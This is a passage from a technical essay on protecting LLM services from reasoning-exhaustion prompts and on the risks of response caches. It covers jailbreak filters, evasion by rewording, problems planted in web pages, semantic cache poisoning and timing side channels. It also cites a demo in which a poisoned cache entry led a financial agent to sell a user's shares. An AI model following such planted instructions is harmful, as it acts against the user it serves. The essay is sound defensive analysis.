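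Perez and Sharma report that the system uses one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that examines whole exchanges. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence against a single attack that works on every question, but an attack that got detailed answers to seven of the eight would not have counted as a success.

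Their results make trained filters the best-supported choice against jailbreaks. They are weaker evidence for using filters against exhausting puzzles, because a puzzle contains no forbidden subject for a constitution to describe. A provider could write a rule against contradictory timetables, but the filter would have to work out whether the conditions contradict each other, which may require much of the reasoning that the provider wants to avoid. For these attacks, a record of prompts that have used a lot of computation is a more natural starting point.

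### False alarms when attacks are rare

As with the red team's judge, a filter's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, and the filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the rest. It flags 900 attacks and 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 ordinary requests, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are correct.

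A stricter threshold raises that share but misses more attacks. In the invented example below, the last row shows the filter just described.

| Similarity threshold | Attacks caught | Ordinary requests flagged | Correct alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 0.05% | 650 | 500 | 57% |
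| 0.85 | 80% | 0.2% | 800 | 1,998 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 catches another 100 attacks but flags another 2,997 ordinary requests, or about 30 for each extra attack caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the provider does after a match. If it blocks the request, about 30 people lose an answer to save the cost of one long reply. If it only applies a generous token cap, most of them may notice nothing.

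False alarms won't be spread evenly, because a database of puzzles will mainly flag people who send puzzles, mathematics and scheduling problems. If 50,000 of the million requests are like this and all 4,995 false alarms fall on them, the filter flags about one in ten of them, although its overall false alarm rate is only 0.5 percent. A provider that tests its filter on general conversation would not discover this.

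The calculation changes during an attack. If attack prompts make up 10 percent of traffic, as in the server simulation by Liu and colleagues, the same filter flags 90,000 attacks and 4,500 ordinary requests in a million, so 95 percent of its alarms are correct. A provider could therefore keep a strict threshold in normal times and lower it when long replies begin to strain its servers. It would have to be sure that an attack was causing the load, since exam season could also bring many difficult mathematics questions.

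### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can change a prompt until the filter lets it through, and adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke several protections for language models, including some of the most advanced, within hours of their release. They see a parallel in computer vision, where a decade of research into resisting manipulated images brought limited progress. Their own tests used attack variants prepared in advance, not prompts from someone probing the updated filter. They say that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works might find ways to exploit it.

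An attacker trying to get past a detection database looks for a prompt that still works but differs enough from every stored entry to avoid a match. Each refusal helps a little, because it shows which version was too similar. If a filter catches 90 percent of variants and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through, and one may be enough for someone who wants a single piece of dangerous information.

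An attacker trying to exhaust a provider's machines needs many successes. If the filter catches 90 percent of the prompts and handling a match takes almost no compute, the same number of messages does a tenth of the damage. If the attacker finds one version that passes and sends it thousands of times, the provider can add that version to the database, which is best at catching repeated prompts. Detection by similarity is therefore better suited to denial of service than to jailbreaks, provided that the entries don't also match too many legitimate puzzles.

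Attackers can also cause a filter to block legitimate users. If the detection database updates itself from live traffic, an attacker can submit a prompt that combines an attack with wording common in ordinary requests. The database may store that prompt, and the filter may then flag other people who use the same wording. An attacker could also place text that resembles a known attack in a shared document or on a web page, so that a filter on fetched content rejects innocent requests to summarise the document or page. These methods deny people the service without using much of the provider's computing capacity.

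A corpus from internal red-teaming is less exposed to this because the provider chooses the entries. If the provider also learns from users' prompts, it can test each proposed entry on a sample of ordinary traffic before activating it. Peng and colleagues similarly tested their regular expressions on known harmless prompts, had the model revise any that matched, and kept only those that passed. A provider can also track how many users each new entry affects and suspend any entry whose matches suddenly increase.

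Developers of these filters generally do not claim that their filters are unbeatable. Vigil's page states that no defence against prompt injection works every time, and recommends using layers to stop at least the common and documented attacks. The case for such filters is that layers and fast updates make attacks take more work. Suppose an attacker sends 100 exhausting prompts an hour that each draw 18,759 tokens. The attack uses about 45 million tokens if the provider takes a day to add a matching entry, but fewer than 2 million if it takes an hour. The attacker then has to search for a new prompt.

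Layers help more when they differ. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent. If a provider builds both from the same attack corpus, they will tend to miss the same new families of attack, and could together still miss close to 10 percent. Either way, their false alarms add up unless both flag the same honest users. A second layer is most useful when it relies on something other than known prompts, such as the load an account has already placed on the servers.

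## The response cache: storing answers to known attacks

A provider that recognises a known attack puzzle can return an answer it has prepared in advance and stored in a response cache. An exact cache matches only copies of a stored prompt, while a semantic cache also matches rewordings.

### From request to stored answer

The seating puzzle from earlier has five guests and the stored answer 24. An exact cache compares text fingerprints, as a detection database can, but its fingerprint must cover everything that affects the answer, including earlier messages in the conversation and any instructions from the application that forwarded the request. If the fingerprint matches the stored one, the system returns "24". If not, a semantic cache returns the answer to the closest stored puzzle, provided the similarity is above the threshold. Otherwise the model answers the request.

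An ordinary cache saves the model's new replies for later users. In a cache for known attacks, the provider should instead write the entries itself and check each answer first, so that the cache doesn't save the model's mistakes. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a system built around a similar store of answers that the operator has vetted offline.

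A user who is dissatisfied with a stored reply and asks for another attempt would receive the same text again. The service could instead pass such requests to the model and count each one as several messages against the user's quota.

### Why reusing the reading saves so little

The appendix to *ReasoningBomb* also suggests reusing the key-value states from an earlier, similar prompt. The shortest attack prompts account for only about 0.35 percent of the tokens, as calculated earlier, and their share of the computation is smaller still. Liu and colleagues put the work of reading a prompt in proportion to

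$$L_{\text{in}}^2\,d + L_{\text{in}}\,d^2$$

With a 60-token prompt, a 17,096-token reply and $d$ = 5,000, a plausible size for a large model, reading the prompt makes up about 0.08 percent of the total work. This figure is rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, but it would have to be more than a hundred times too low before reading mattered much.

Reuse is more valuable when the attacker plants a problem in a long document. In one of the OverThink experiments, OpenAI's o1 read an average of 7,603 tokens, most of them from web pages, and generated about 7,200. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro's input price as $60 per million tokens. At that price and the output price of $270 given earlier, reading would cost 46 cents of a $2.40 total, or 19 percent. A key-value cache could save most of the reading cost if many users asked about the same unchanged page and the page came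 first in the prompt. The planted problem would still trigger the reasoning, which accounts for most of the total cost.

### How many attacks a cache has to match

Nearly all of the saving therefore has to come from returning a stored or shortened answer. Let $h$ be the share of attack prompts that the cache matches. If a match costs nothing, the attacks' share of all generated tokens is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,pA}{(1-h)\,pA + (1-p)B}$$

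where $p$ is again the share of requests that are attacks, $A$ the tokens an attack draws and $B$ the tokens an ordinary request draws. The table uses 10 percent attack traffic, 18,759 tokens per attack and 1,158 per ordinary request.

| Attacks matched | Average tokens per attack | Attacks' share of tokens | Reduction in all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,759 | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 9,380 | 47% | 32% |
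| 75% | 4,690 | 31% | 48% |
| 90% | 1,876 | 15% | 58% |
| 94% | 1,126 | 10% | 60% |

If the cache matches half of the attacks, attacks still account for nearly half of the tokens. The cache has to match about 94 percent of attacks before the average attack uses no more tokens than a simple factual question.

Liu and colleagues did not measure what share of their puzzles a cache would match. If someone kept sending the same puzzle, even an exact cache would match every request after the first. The researchers anticipated this and added the reward for variety partly to make caching less effective.

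Preparing the answers uses tokens, which reduces the saving. If the provider runs the model three times on each puzzle, an entry takes about 56,000 tokens to prepare and saves that many after three matches. But if users only send one in a hundred of the stored puzzles, each of those has to match 300 times on average to offset the tokens used on the whole collection. The red team needs to run the puzzles anyway to confirm that they work, so the additional work may be mainly in checking the answers. The provider can also do this work at night or whenever its machines are idle.

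### Which answer to store

The two trials on DeepSeek's public chatbot, described earlier, show why the answers need checking. In the word puzzle, the model answered "tighe", which has only two of the five vowels the puzzle required. A person can see within a minute that the puzzle has no solution, because a five-letter word with all five vowels has no room for the consonants that another condition requires.

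The reply to the number puzzle was right that no solution exists, but it also offered a sequence that supposedly met every condition except one. That sequence repeats two numbers that the rules did not allow it to repeat. A provider that checked only the conclusion before caching the whole reply would have stored the false claim too.

The best entry is a checked solution. Checking is often much easier than solving, because a program can test a proposed timetable against each condition in turn. If the puzzle is small, the program can also prove that no solution exists. Seven events in seven hours have only 5,040 possible orders, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. The stored answer can then be one sentence naming two conditions that contradict each other, which is more useful to a student than ten minutes of failed attempts.

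If the provider can neither solve the puzzle nor prove it impossible, it can store a statement that it has found no solution. The statement must not imply that none exists. An honest user learns little from it, but is not misled and can ask for a new attempt. Other puzzles can't be answered without more information. One of the paper's example prompts is a counting question that omits details needed for the count, and the right reply is to ask for them.

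A shortened attempt is the easiest answer to prepare and usually the worst. A reasoning model's first few thousand tokens are mostly reasoning, which many services hide, so a reply cut off early may contain nothing the user can read. If the provider instead prompts the model to answer briefly, the result may be a confident guess. A short attempt is acceptable if it includes the progress made, such as having narrowed the possibilities to three.

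For puzzles that differ only in their numbers, the provider could store a small program instead of a fixed answer. The seating puzzle with $n$ guests has $(n-1)!$ solutions, so one entry could return 24 for five guests and 120 for six. The system would still have to extract the right numbers and detect any extra condition, such as two guests who refuse to sit together.

### Small changes that alter the answer

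A user can rephrase a request that a filter wrongly blocks, or complain, but may have no way to tell when a cache returns the answer to somebody else's question. For this reason, *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about company data, calls a cache with false matches "strictly worse than no cache". Its designers would rather miss a valid match than return a false one, because a miss only means that the system has to repeat the work.

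The researchers tested their cache on 200 questions. In 146 of them, a small change, such as a different company, a different purpose or an added "not", made the stored answer wrong. A cache relying on embeddings alone would have matched all 146 to stored questions and answered them wrongly. With several further checks, which took about 20 milliseconds, the system made no false matches and still recognised 47 of 54 genuine rewordings. They expanded the 200 questions from only 50 originals, so this result is weaker evidence than 146 independent questions would provide. Even with independent questions, a system with a true error rate of 2 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors.

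Attack puzzles are full of details that affect the answer but barely change the embedding. For example, changing "before" to "after" in one condition of a timetable puzzle can make an impossible problem solvable.

False matches can also outnumber correct ones. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), a paper mainly about attackers who cause false matches on purpose, proves a simple lower bound. If a cache matches a share $m$ of all requests but holds the right answer for only a share $c$, then at least

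$$1 - \frac{c}{m}$$

of its matches are wrong. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are puzzles for which the cache holds the right answer, but it matches 0.4 percent of requests. At least three quarters of the people who receive a stored answer then receive the wrong one. Because attacks are normally rare, a cache for attack puzzles can easily end up in this position.

### Checking a match before using it

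A cache can catch false matches by having the model begin answering the new request. *LaCache* (2026) stores a fingerprint of the first few tokens of each reply. When a request matches a stored one, the model generates the same number of tokens, and the system returns the stored answer only if the two fingerprints agree. If they don't, the model can continue from the tokens it has already written, so the check wastes little computation. This should work well when different questions lead to different openings, but it looks less promising for puzzles, because a reasoning model may begin the same way for five guests as for six and reach different numbers only later.

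The provider could instead ask a second model whether the two requests have the same answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching* argues against this while the user waits, since the extra model call slows down many requests and uses up much of the saving. That argument is good for ordinary traffic, where an answer may need only a few hundred tokens, but much weaker for a cache of exhausting puzzles. The second model would run only on requests that resemble a stored puzzle, and if it generates 200 tokens, it uses about 1 percent of what an average attack would. The provider should still cap the second model's output, in case it starts solving the puzzle instead of comparing the two requests.

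*MVR-cache* (2026) changes how prompts are compared by giving each segment of a prompt its own embedding, so that one altered condition is more likely to stand out. The method requires training a model to choose the segments. In the researchers' experiments, it found more matches than vCache, an established semantic cache, at the same permitted error rate.

### What an error guarantee covers

vCache, which Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an operator set a maximum error rate. Its developers found that correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily in similarity and that the best threshold varies widely from one stored prompt to another, according to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*. A single threshold for the whole cache therefore either allows too many errors or accepts little besides exact copies. vCache learns a separate threshold for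 each stored prompt from feedback on earlier matches.

The guarantee causes vCache to miss some matches. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) measured how often vCache could answer ordinary requests. Depending on the dataset, it answered between 0.2 and 8 percent of them with an error limit of 0.5 percent, and between 0.8 and 28 percent with a limit of 2 percent. Its matching was also stricter than necessary, since its actual error rates were between about a fifth and two thirds of the limit. At the 0.5 percent limit, a new method called Surplus raised the lowest hit rate from 0.2 to 2.2 percent.

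These hit rates do not predict how a cache would perform against attacks, because an attacker may send the same puzzle a thousand times, while most ordinary questions have no earlier equivalent. The guarantee is harder to apply to attacks, since a provider first has to know what the percentage refers to. If the limit is 0.5 percent of all requests, and the attack cache answers only 0.1 percent of requests, every one of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. When matches are rare, the provider needs a limit on the share of the cache's answers that are wrong.

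What counts as an error also matters. If a cache learns its thresholds by comparing stored answers with the model's fresh ones, the stored answer "tighe" would count as correct whenever the model gave it again. The error limit would then apply to disagreements with the model rather than to wrong answers.

Learning thresholds from live traffic may also require running the model on new puzzles to find out whether stored answers fit them, which is the computation the cache is meant to avoid. A red team could instead write variants of each stored puzzle beforehand, some with the same answer and some with a different one, and use them to set the threshold.

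### Conversations and planted problems

"What if there were six?" makes sense only after the question about five guests, so a cache that looks at single messages can't answer it. *MemBoost* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of running language models, points to research on caches that take the conversation into account. More simply, a provider could use its attack cache only for opening messages and token caps for later ones. An attacker could get around this by starting with a greeting, but the cache would at least not give people answers that ignore their earlier messages.

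Problems planted in web pages are harder to cache. The first version of *OVERTHINK*, from February 2025, discusses exact and semantic caching as defences. With semantic caching, the system finds a similar harmless query and gives the model that query instead of the one with the manipulated text. The model still runs, but the planted problem never reaches it. The user also loses any new information on the page, which may have been what they were looking for. Kumar and colleagues did not test the idea, and their 2026 revision no longer discusses caching.

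An exact cache could help in a narrower case, when thousands of people ask an assistant the same question about the same popular page. The system can reason through the problem planted in the page once and reuse the answer until the page or the question changes.

### When stored answers expire

Some stored answers can go out of date, though others, such as the number of ways to seat five guests, will not change. The answer to a puzzle may depend on a current timetable, and a safe reply to a jailbreak may follow a policy the provider has since revised. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system keeps using a stored answer after the facts behind it have changed.

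Many systems decide whether to trust a stored answer by counting its successes and failures. Suppose an entry that answers a varying question was right 95 percent of the time until a change in the facts reduced its accuracy to 75 percent. If each success adds one point and each failure subtracts one, the entry still gains an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points per use, so its score keeps rising. If each failure subtracts seven points instead, the entry loses an average of one point per use, while an entry that is still right 95 percent of the time gains 0.6.

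Zhou and colleagues derive the weight of seven from the two failure rates. In their calculations, a rule using this weight detects the change after about 41 uses, while a rule using equal weights takes 5.7 times as long. Both rules would wrongly retire a healthy entry about once in 160,000 uses. In experiments with five language models, users received 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers with two common counting methods as with the researchers' method.

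These methods work only if stored answers are used regularly and someone can verify the results. Zhou and colleagues show that rare questions may change before a system has gathered enough evidence to trust their stored answers. Most entries in an attack cache will rarely match a prompt, so the provider has to test them itself rather than wait for live traffic to reveal the bad ones.

The release of a new model version is a good time to retest the stored puzzles. If the new model solves a puzzle quickly, the provider should remove that entry, because it no longer saves much and can still cause false matches. Running 10,000 puzzles to the end could take about 188 million tokens. Stopping each reply at 5,000 tokens limits the total to 50 million and still shows which puzzles the new model solves quickly.

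### Simpler remedies

A token quota limits an attacker's usage even when the provider does not recognise the attack. Under a quota of 100 messages a day, an attacker whose messages each use 18,759 tokens can use nearly 1.9 million tokens a day. If the provider gave each account 500,000 tokens a day, a user could ask about 430 simple factual questions, 41 competition mathematics problems or 26 attack puzzles. An attacker with several accounts gets several quotas, but the provider knows the maximum cost of each account and can set the subscription price accordingly. People who regularly ask difficult questions would reach the limit sooner than they do now.

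Charging by use makes a direct attacker pay for the tokens, though many customers prefer a predictable bill. Neither usage charges nor token quotas protect an innocent user who reads a page with a planted problem. The attack would use up that user's quota or money, and because services often hide the model's reasoning, the user might never find out why.

Providers can also lower a model's reasoning effort. Kumar and colleagues tried o1's three effort settings on five questions. Under attack, the model used 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, 7,313 at medium and 10,176 at high. Low effort roughly halved token use, but the attack still made the model use 14 times its normal number of reasoning tokens. The researchers suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's question alone, without looking at the retrieved text. This could work well against problems planted in that text, but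 not when the user's question is itself the attack.

Stopping replies early could save many tokens, but only if the system can recognise which ones to stop. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a check of the first 2,000 tokens flagged 1.3 percent of attacks. Replies to attacks averaged 19,698 tokens, so stopping the flagged ones would save about 230 tokens per attack, or 1.2 percent, before counting the computation the checks require.

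A provider could also predict which prompts will lead to long replies and send them to a separate queue, so that they don't hold up short jobs. It would not need to decide whether a long job is an attack. Liu and colleagues built a program that could help with this, though they made it to train their attacker with less computation. It uses a model's internal state after reading a prompt to predict how long the model will reason. Given two puzzles, it picked the one with the longer reasoning about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even for a model it had not been trained on. The researchers tested it only on puzzles, and not as a defence.

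In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the token caps and filters described earlier against these attacks. In their 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial or open safety filters flagged none of their planted problems. Having GPT-4o remove irrelevant text stopped the extra reasoning for problems written to fit the page, but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. Having it rewrite the page worked better, although problems written to fit the page still increased reasoning by half. Neither group tested a response cache, token quotas or charging by use.

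A provider can keep the cache's matching threshold very strict and cap the response length for looser matches. If half of the attacks match closely enough to receive a stored answer, 40 percent match loosely and run with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 10 percent get through, the average attack uses at most 3,514 tokens. If attacks make up 10 percent of traffic, they use about 25 percent of the tokens, compared with 47 percent for the strict cache alone. An honest user whose puzzle matches loosely gets an answer to the question they asked, if the model can finish within the cap.

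## How stored answers can be abused

A response cache reuses one user's answer for others, so an attacker who gets a false answer into the cache can mislead everyone whose request matches that entry. Security researchers call this cache poisoning. The attacker deliberately causes the kind of false match that happens by accident in the previous section.

### Similar keys and secure hashes

A cache finds each stored answer by a key. Many programs compute keys with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. With a secure hash function, even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. Ideally, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with probability one half, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. An attacker therefore can't work gradually towards somebody else's code, because an almost correct guess looks no different from any other wrong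 guess.

A semantic cache uses embeddings as keys. Two wordings of the same question must have nearly the same embedding, or the cache will match little besides copies. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* describes this as a built-in conflict between performance and security, because an attacker can exploit the same closeness that makes the cache useful.

The previous section applied the paper's lower bound on false matches, $1 - c/m$, to rare attacks. If the cache matches a share $m$ of requests and holds the right answer for a share $c$, at most $c$ can be matched correctly. At least $m - c$ of all requests therefore receive a wrong answer, which is a share $1 - c/m$ of the matched requests.

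If 30 percent of requests match a stored answer, but a stored answer would be correct for at most 20 percent of all requests, at least a third of the matches are wrong. If the operator loosens the matching threshold until 40 percent match, at least half are wrong.

The bound doesn't involve an attacker, and it doesn't limit errors in a cache that matches fewer requests than it could answer correctly. If only 10 percent of requests match in this example, the matches could all be right or all be wrong. The bound shows that matching too many requests causes errors, but the evidence that attackers can exploit semantic caches comes from experiments. The conflict doesn't affect an exact cache, which can use a secure hash.

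### Poisoning working caches

The researchers took 50 ordinary questions and tried to make each one match an entry they had planted. They tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, at a similarity threshold of 0.8, as well as the caching services of Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure. They planted the entries by sending prompts as any user could and letting the system store the model's replies, without editing any entries directly.

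Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, used a different method to attack the same three systems and a service from Alibaba. Their measure was slightly different, because they counted successful attacks, while the first group counted questions that matched a planted entry.

| Cache | *From Similarity to Vulnerability* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 88% |
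| AWS | 80.6% | 82% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 89% |
| Alibaba | not tested | 87% |

With only 50 questions, the margin of error in the first column is around ten percentage points, so the difference between AWS and Azure may be due to chance. But two groups using different methods both succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on every system they tried, which is good evidence that the weakness is general.

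An attacker doesn't always get the intended result from a match, because the model may have refused the planted instructions. In GPTCache, 81.1 percent of the questions received a reply that followed the instructions. The harm depends on the application. Wu and colleagues list false medical advice, hidden advertising, links to fraudulent websites and refusals that deny everyone an answer. In a demonstration by the other group, a user asked a financial agent about market news and received a planted entry, which led to the sale of 5,000 shares from the user's account.

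Planted entries may not last long in an ordinary cache. Alibaba's service deletes entries after ten seconds by default. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and removes old ones to make room, so at 100 new entries per second it would replace them all in about ten seconds. Wu and colleagues reply that an attacker can check whether an entry is still there and replant it if it is gone, and that even occasional success is enough to spread misinformation. A cache of answers to attack puzzles would keep its entries much longer, perhaps until the next model version, so a planted entry could do harm for months.

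### Who writes the entries

In all these experiments, the cache automatically stored replies to users' prompts. If only the provider writes entries, using prompts found by red-teaming and checked answers, users cannot plant one. An attacker could still write a web page or document that makes someone else's request match the wrong entry, but the victim would receive one of the provider's own answers, whose content the attacker could not choose and which would probably look out of place.

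The appendix to *ReasoningBomb* proposes one store of prompts found by red-teaming and another of prompts that have led to very long outputs. Users cannot add to the first, but anyone with an account can add to the second by making the model write a very long reply, which attackers know how to do. The length of a reply is also no evidence that it is true.

Nobody has published a test of poisoning against a cache that admits only long replies. Such a cache may be harder to poison than an ordinary one, because the attacker's prompt has to draw a long reply, produce the false answer and match an innocent question. A provider should not rely on this difficulty, because the length requirement was designed to save computation, not as a security check.

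Checking answers before storing them removes most of the danger, but an answer can be correct for the attacker's prompt and still wrong for other users whose requests match that prompt. Cache entries that come from live traffic therefore need the same testing on ordinary requests as new entries in a detection database.

An attacker can evade a closed cache by rewording a puzzle until it matches no stored entry. Loosening the matching threshold catches more rewordings, but in a cache that users can fill, it also makes poisoned entries easier to plant. A provider that keeps its own entries separate from those users add can set a different threshold for each.

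### What an instant reply reveals

If a model immediately answers a puzzle that normally takes it minutes, the answer is almost certainly in the cache. An attacker can then infer that somebody else recently sent something similar, if the cache is filled from users' prompts, or that the provider knows about that attack, if the provider wrote the entries.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 puzzles and the cache matches 900 of them. Sending each puzzle once makes the model generate about 1.9 million tokens, an average of 1,876 per message. The attacker now knows which 100 puzzles got through and can send only those, at 18,759 tokens per message. This tenfold increase lasts until the provider notices and adds the remaining puzzles to the cache. Blocking the known puzzles instead of returning stored answers would reveal the same information.

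The best evidence on timing concerns key-value caches, where a cache hit saves much less time than a stored answer does because the model still has to write its reply. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another and measured how soon the first token arrived. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, because ordinary network delays could hide the difference in a single measurement.

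Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. An outsider could in principle learn whether someone had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning, such as a company's confidential instructions to its model. The researchers could not reconstruct unknown prompts token by token, because one wrong guess ends the match and each guess adds the attacker's own prompt to the cache, which spoils later measurements.

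The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI had shared the cache of one of its embedding models among all customers, and stopped doing so. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, had shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

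Later tests suggest that providers now normally keep accounts separate, but that this separation can fail. Between November and December 2025, *CacheProbe* found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when customers connected directly. It did find sharing when customers connected through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, because OpenRouter used its own credentials for everyone and each provider saw a single customer. Groq reported reuse of cached material in all the tests between different OpenRouter accounts, and OpenAI reported it in 4.8 percent. The sharing disappeared when OpenRouter's users supplied their own credentials for the provider.

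Gu and colleagues suggest delaying cached replies so that they take as long as new ones. The provider would still save computation, but users would no longer get faster replies. If a puzzle takes a long time to solve, an honest student might wait ten minutes for an answer that was ready at once. A provider that reports how many reasoning tokens it used would also have to disguise that number. Hiding from attackers which puzzles are in the cache hardly seems worth this much trouble, particularly if the provider can add new ones quickly.

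### Secret salts and screening

A salt is a secret string that the provider adds to every prompt before computing its embedding. Stored prompts and new requests get the same salt, so similar requests still match. An attacker who prepares a prompt on a copy of the embedding model doesn't know the salt, so the prompt may not match the stored entry it targets. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* reports that salting lowered the rate of attack matches by at most 21 percentage points, from a starting rate above 80 percent. It does not report how many legitimate matches salting prevented. If the salt leaked, the provider would have to choose a new one and recompute every stored embedding.

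Providers can also screen prompts before storing the replies. This adds no delay for later users, because the check runs only once per entry. A perplexity filter fails against planted prompts in fluent language, just as it failed against ReasoningBomb's puzzles. Wu and colleagues also found that existing filters performed poorly. Their own defence scored 0.87 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem. *LaCache* tested a check of the question and reply together, and between 41 and 72 percent of successfully prepared attacks still matched.

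### Comparing the start of the reply

LaCache checks the first few tokens of a fresh reply against the stored one. It relies on the assumption that an attacker controls the stored prompt but not what the model will write for the victim. To deceive the victim, the stored answer has to differ from the right one, and the difference should normally show early. The researchers prove that the check detects such attacks with high probability, provided that the two answers differ enough in meaning and that their openings reflect the difference.

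In the main experiments, attackers who had already obtained a harmful reply matched their target in 79 to 95 percent of cases without the defence and in 0 to 4 percent with it. Another type of attack still matched 14 percent of the time with the defence. The claim of "near zero" in the paper's abstract is therefore fair for most of the attacks tested. With the defence, the cache kept 85 to 93 percent of legitimate matches, compared with 95 to 100 percent without it.

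Each check took 68.6 milliseconds in the standard optimised version, while computing an embedding took about 10. The check adds noticeable time to an ordinary cache lookup, but the delay is negligible for a puzzle that takes minutes. The researchers estimate that the system preserves 73 to 97 percent of the computational savings of an unprotected cache.

Attackers can get around the check by making the false content appear late in the reply. In the most successful variant, 17 percent of attempts got past both the matching and the check. The researchers note that in 29 of the 34 successful cases the right answer came first, often contradicting the false content that followed and making the deception less convincing. This applies much less to a link to a fraudulent website, which can follow a correct answer without contradicting it.

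Small factual errors are a more serious problem. In one of the paper's examples, the stored answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and its opening has a similarity of 0.824 to the right answer's opening. An answer that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scores 0.827. Both false answers would therefore pass the researchers' threshold for the same models, which is 0.70. Solutions to puzzles often differ only in a number or a name, so LaCache would probably give them little protection.

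*Similarity Is Not Validity*, which shares several authors with *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, compared LaCache with other defences, all set to reject about 5 percent of legitimate matches. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defence blocked.

| Defence | Attack from *From Similarity to Vulnerability* | Attack by Wu and colleagues | New attack in fluent language | Added time per match |
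|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter similarity threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 78.7 ms |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| LaCache, unoptimised | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| The team's own defence | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.021 ms |

Salting does far better in the first column than in the earlier paper, where it removed at most 21 points. The stricter threshold probably explains most of this, since it blocked 95.5 percent of these attacks on its own. The column for fluent attacks slightly understates LaCache's protection, because many planted entries did not contain a false answer. When only false answers that reached a user are counted, LaCache reduced the fluent attack's success rate from 30.0 to 5.6 percent. Wu and colleagues' attack still succeeded 44.9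 percent of the time against LaCache.

The team's own defence looks for text in the stored prompt that does not belong to the question. A planted prompt must contain such text, because otherwise the model would have answered correctly. The system computes embeddings for shortened versions of each stored prompt in advance. It rejects a match if a shortened version is closer to the new request than the full prompt is and the stored answer appears to depend on the removed text. This takes almost no time when a request arrives, but needs 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage per entry. Attackers who tailored their prompts to the defence succeeded in at most 8.7 percent of attempts, compared with 58.7 percent for the same attack without the defence.

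These results are promising, but the same team designed the defence and one of the three attacks, and nobody else has published a test of the defence. It also fails to prevent many accidental errors. On one set of real chat prompts, 84.2 percent of matches were wrong at a threshold of 0.90, with no attacker involved. The defence rejected 30.6 percent of all matches, most of them wrong, which implies that more than three quarters of the remaining matches were still wrong.

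### Separate caches for each user

If each account has its own cache, attackers can poison only their own answers and can't learn anything about other people from the speed of a reply. How much of the cache's benefit is lost depends on what it stores. Gu and colleagues expect key-value caches to keep much of their benefit, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. Response caches lose more, since Wu and colleagues note that one person seldom asks similar questions repeatedly, so most of the saving comes from sharing answers between people.

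Attack traffic is an exception, since an attacker may send the same puzzle repeatedly. Suppose an attacker sends one puzzle 100 times from each of ten accounts, and each reply takes 18,759 tokens. Without a cache, the model generates 18.8 million tokens. With a shared cache it generates one reply, and with a separate cache for each account it generates ten, or 187,590 tokens, which is still 99 percent fewer than without a cache. If the attacker never repeats a puzzle, separate caches save nothing, and a shared cache filled from live traffic helps only if it recognises new puzzles as similar to old ones.

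A provider can combine the two designs by sharing entries it has written and checked itself with all users, while keeping automatically added entries within the account whose requests created them. When many accounts start sending the same puzzle, staff can verify an answer and move it to the shared cache. If users connect through a gateway like OpenRouter, the provider would need a separate identifier for each of them, or they would all share one "private" cache.

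## What users, customers and evaluators are owed

Even if attackers can't tamper with a store of checked answers, the people who receive those answers have interests of their own. Whether a provider may use stored answers is a separate question from whether it must disclose this, because concealing an otherwise harmless practice can be wrong.

### The argument for stored answers

The argument in favour has three premises and a conclusion:

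1. Prompts that waste computation harm other users, who wait longer or can't use the service.
2. A provider may protect the capacity that its users share.
3. A stored answer serves the person who asks as well as a fresh one would.
4. So a provider may return stored answers to prompts that it knows to be wasteful.

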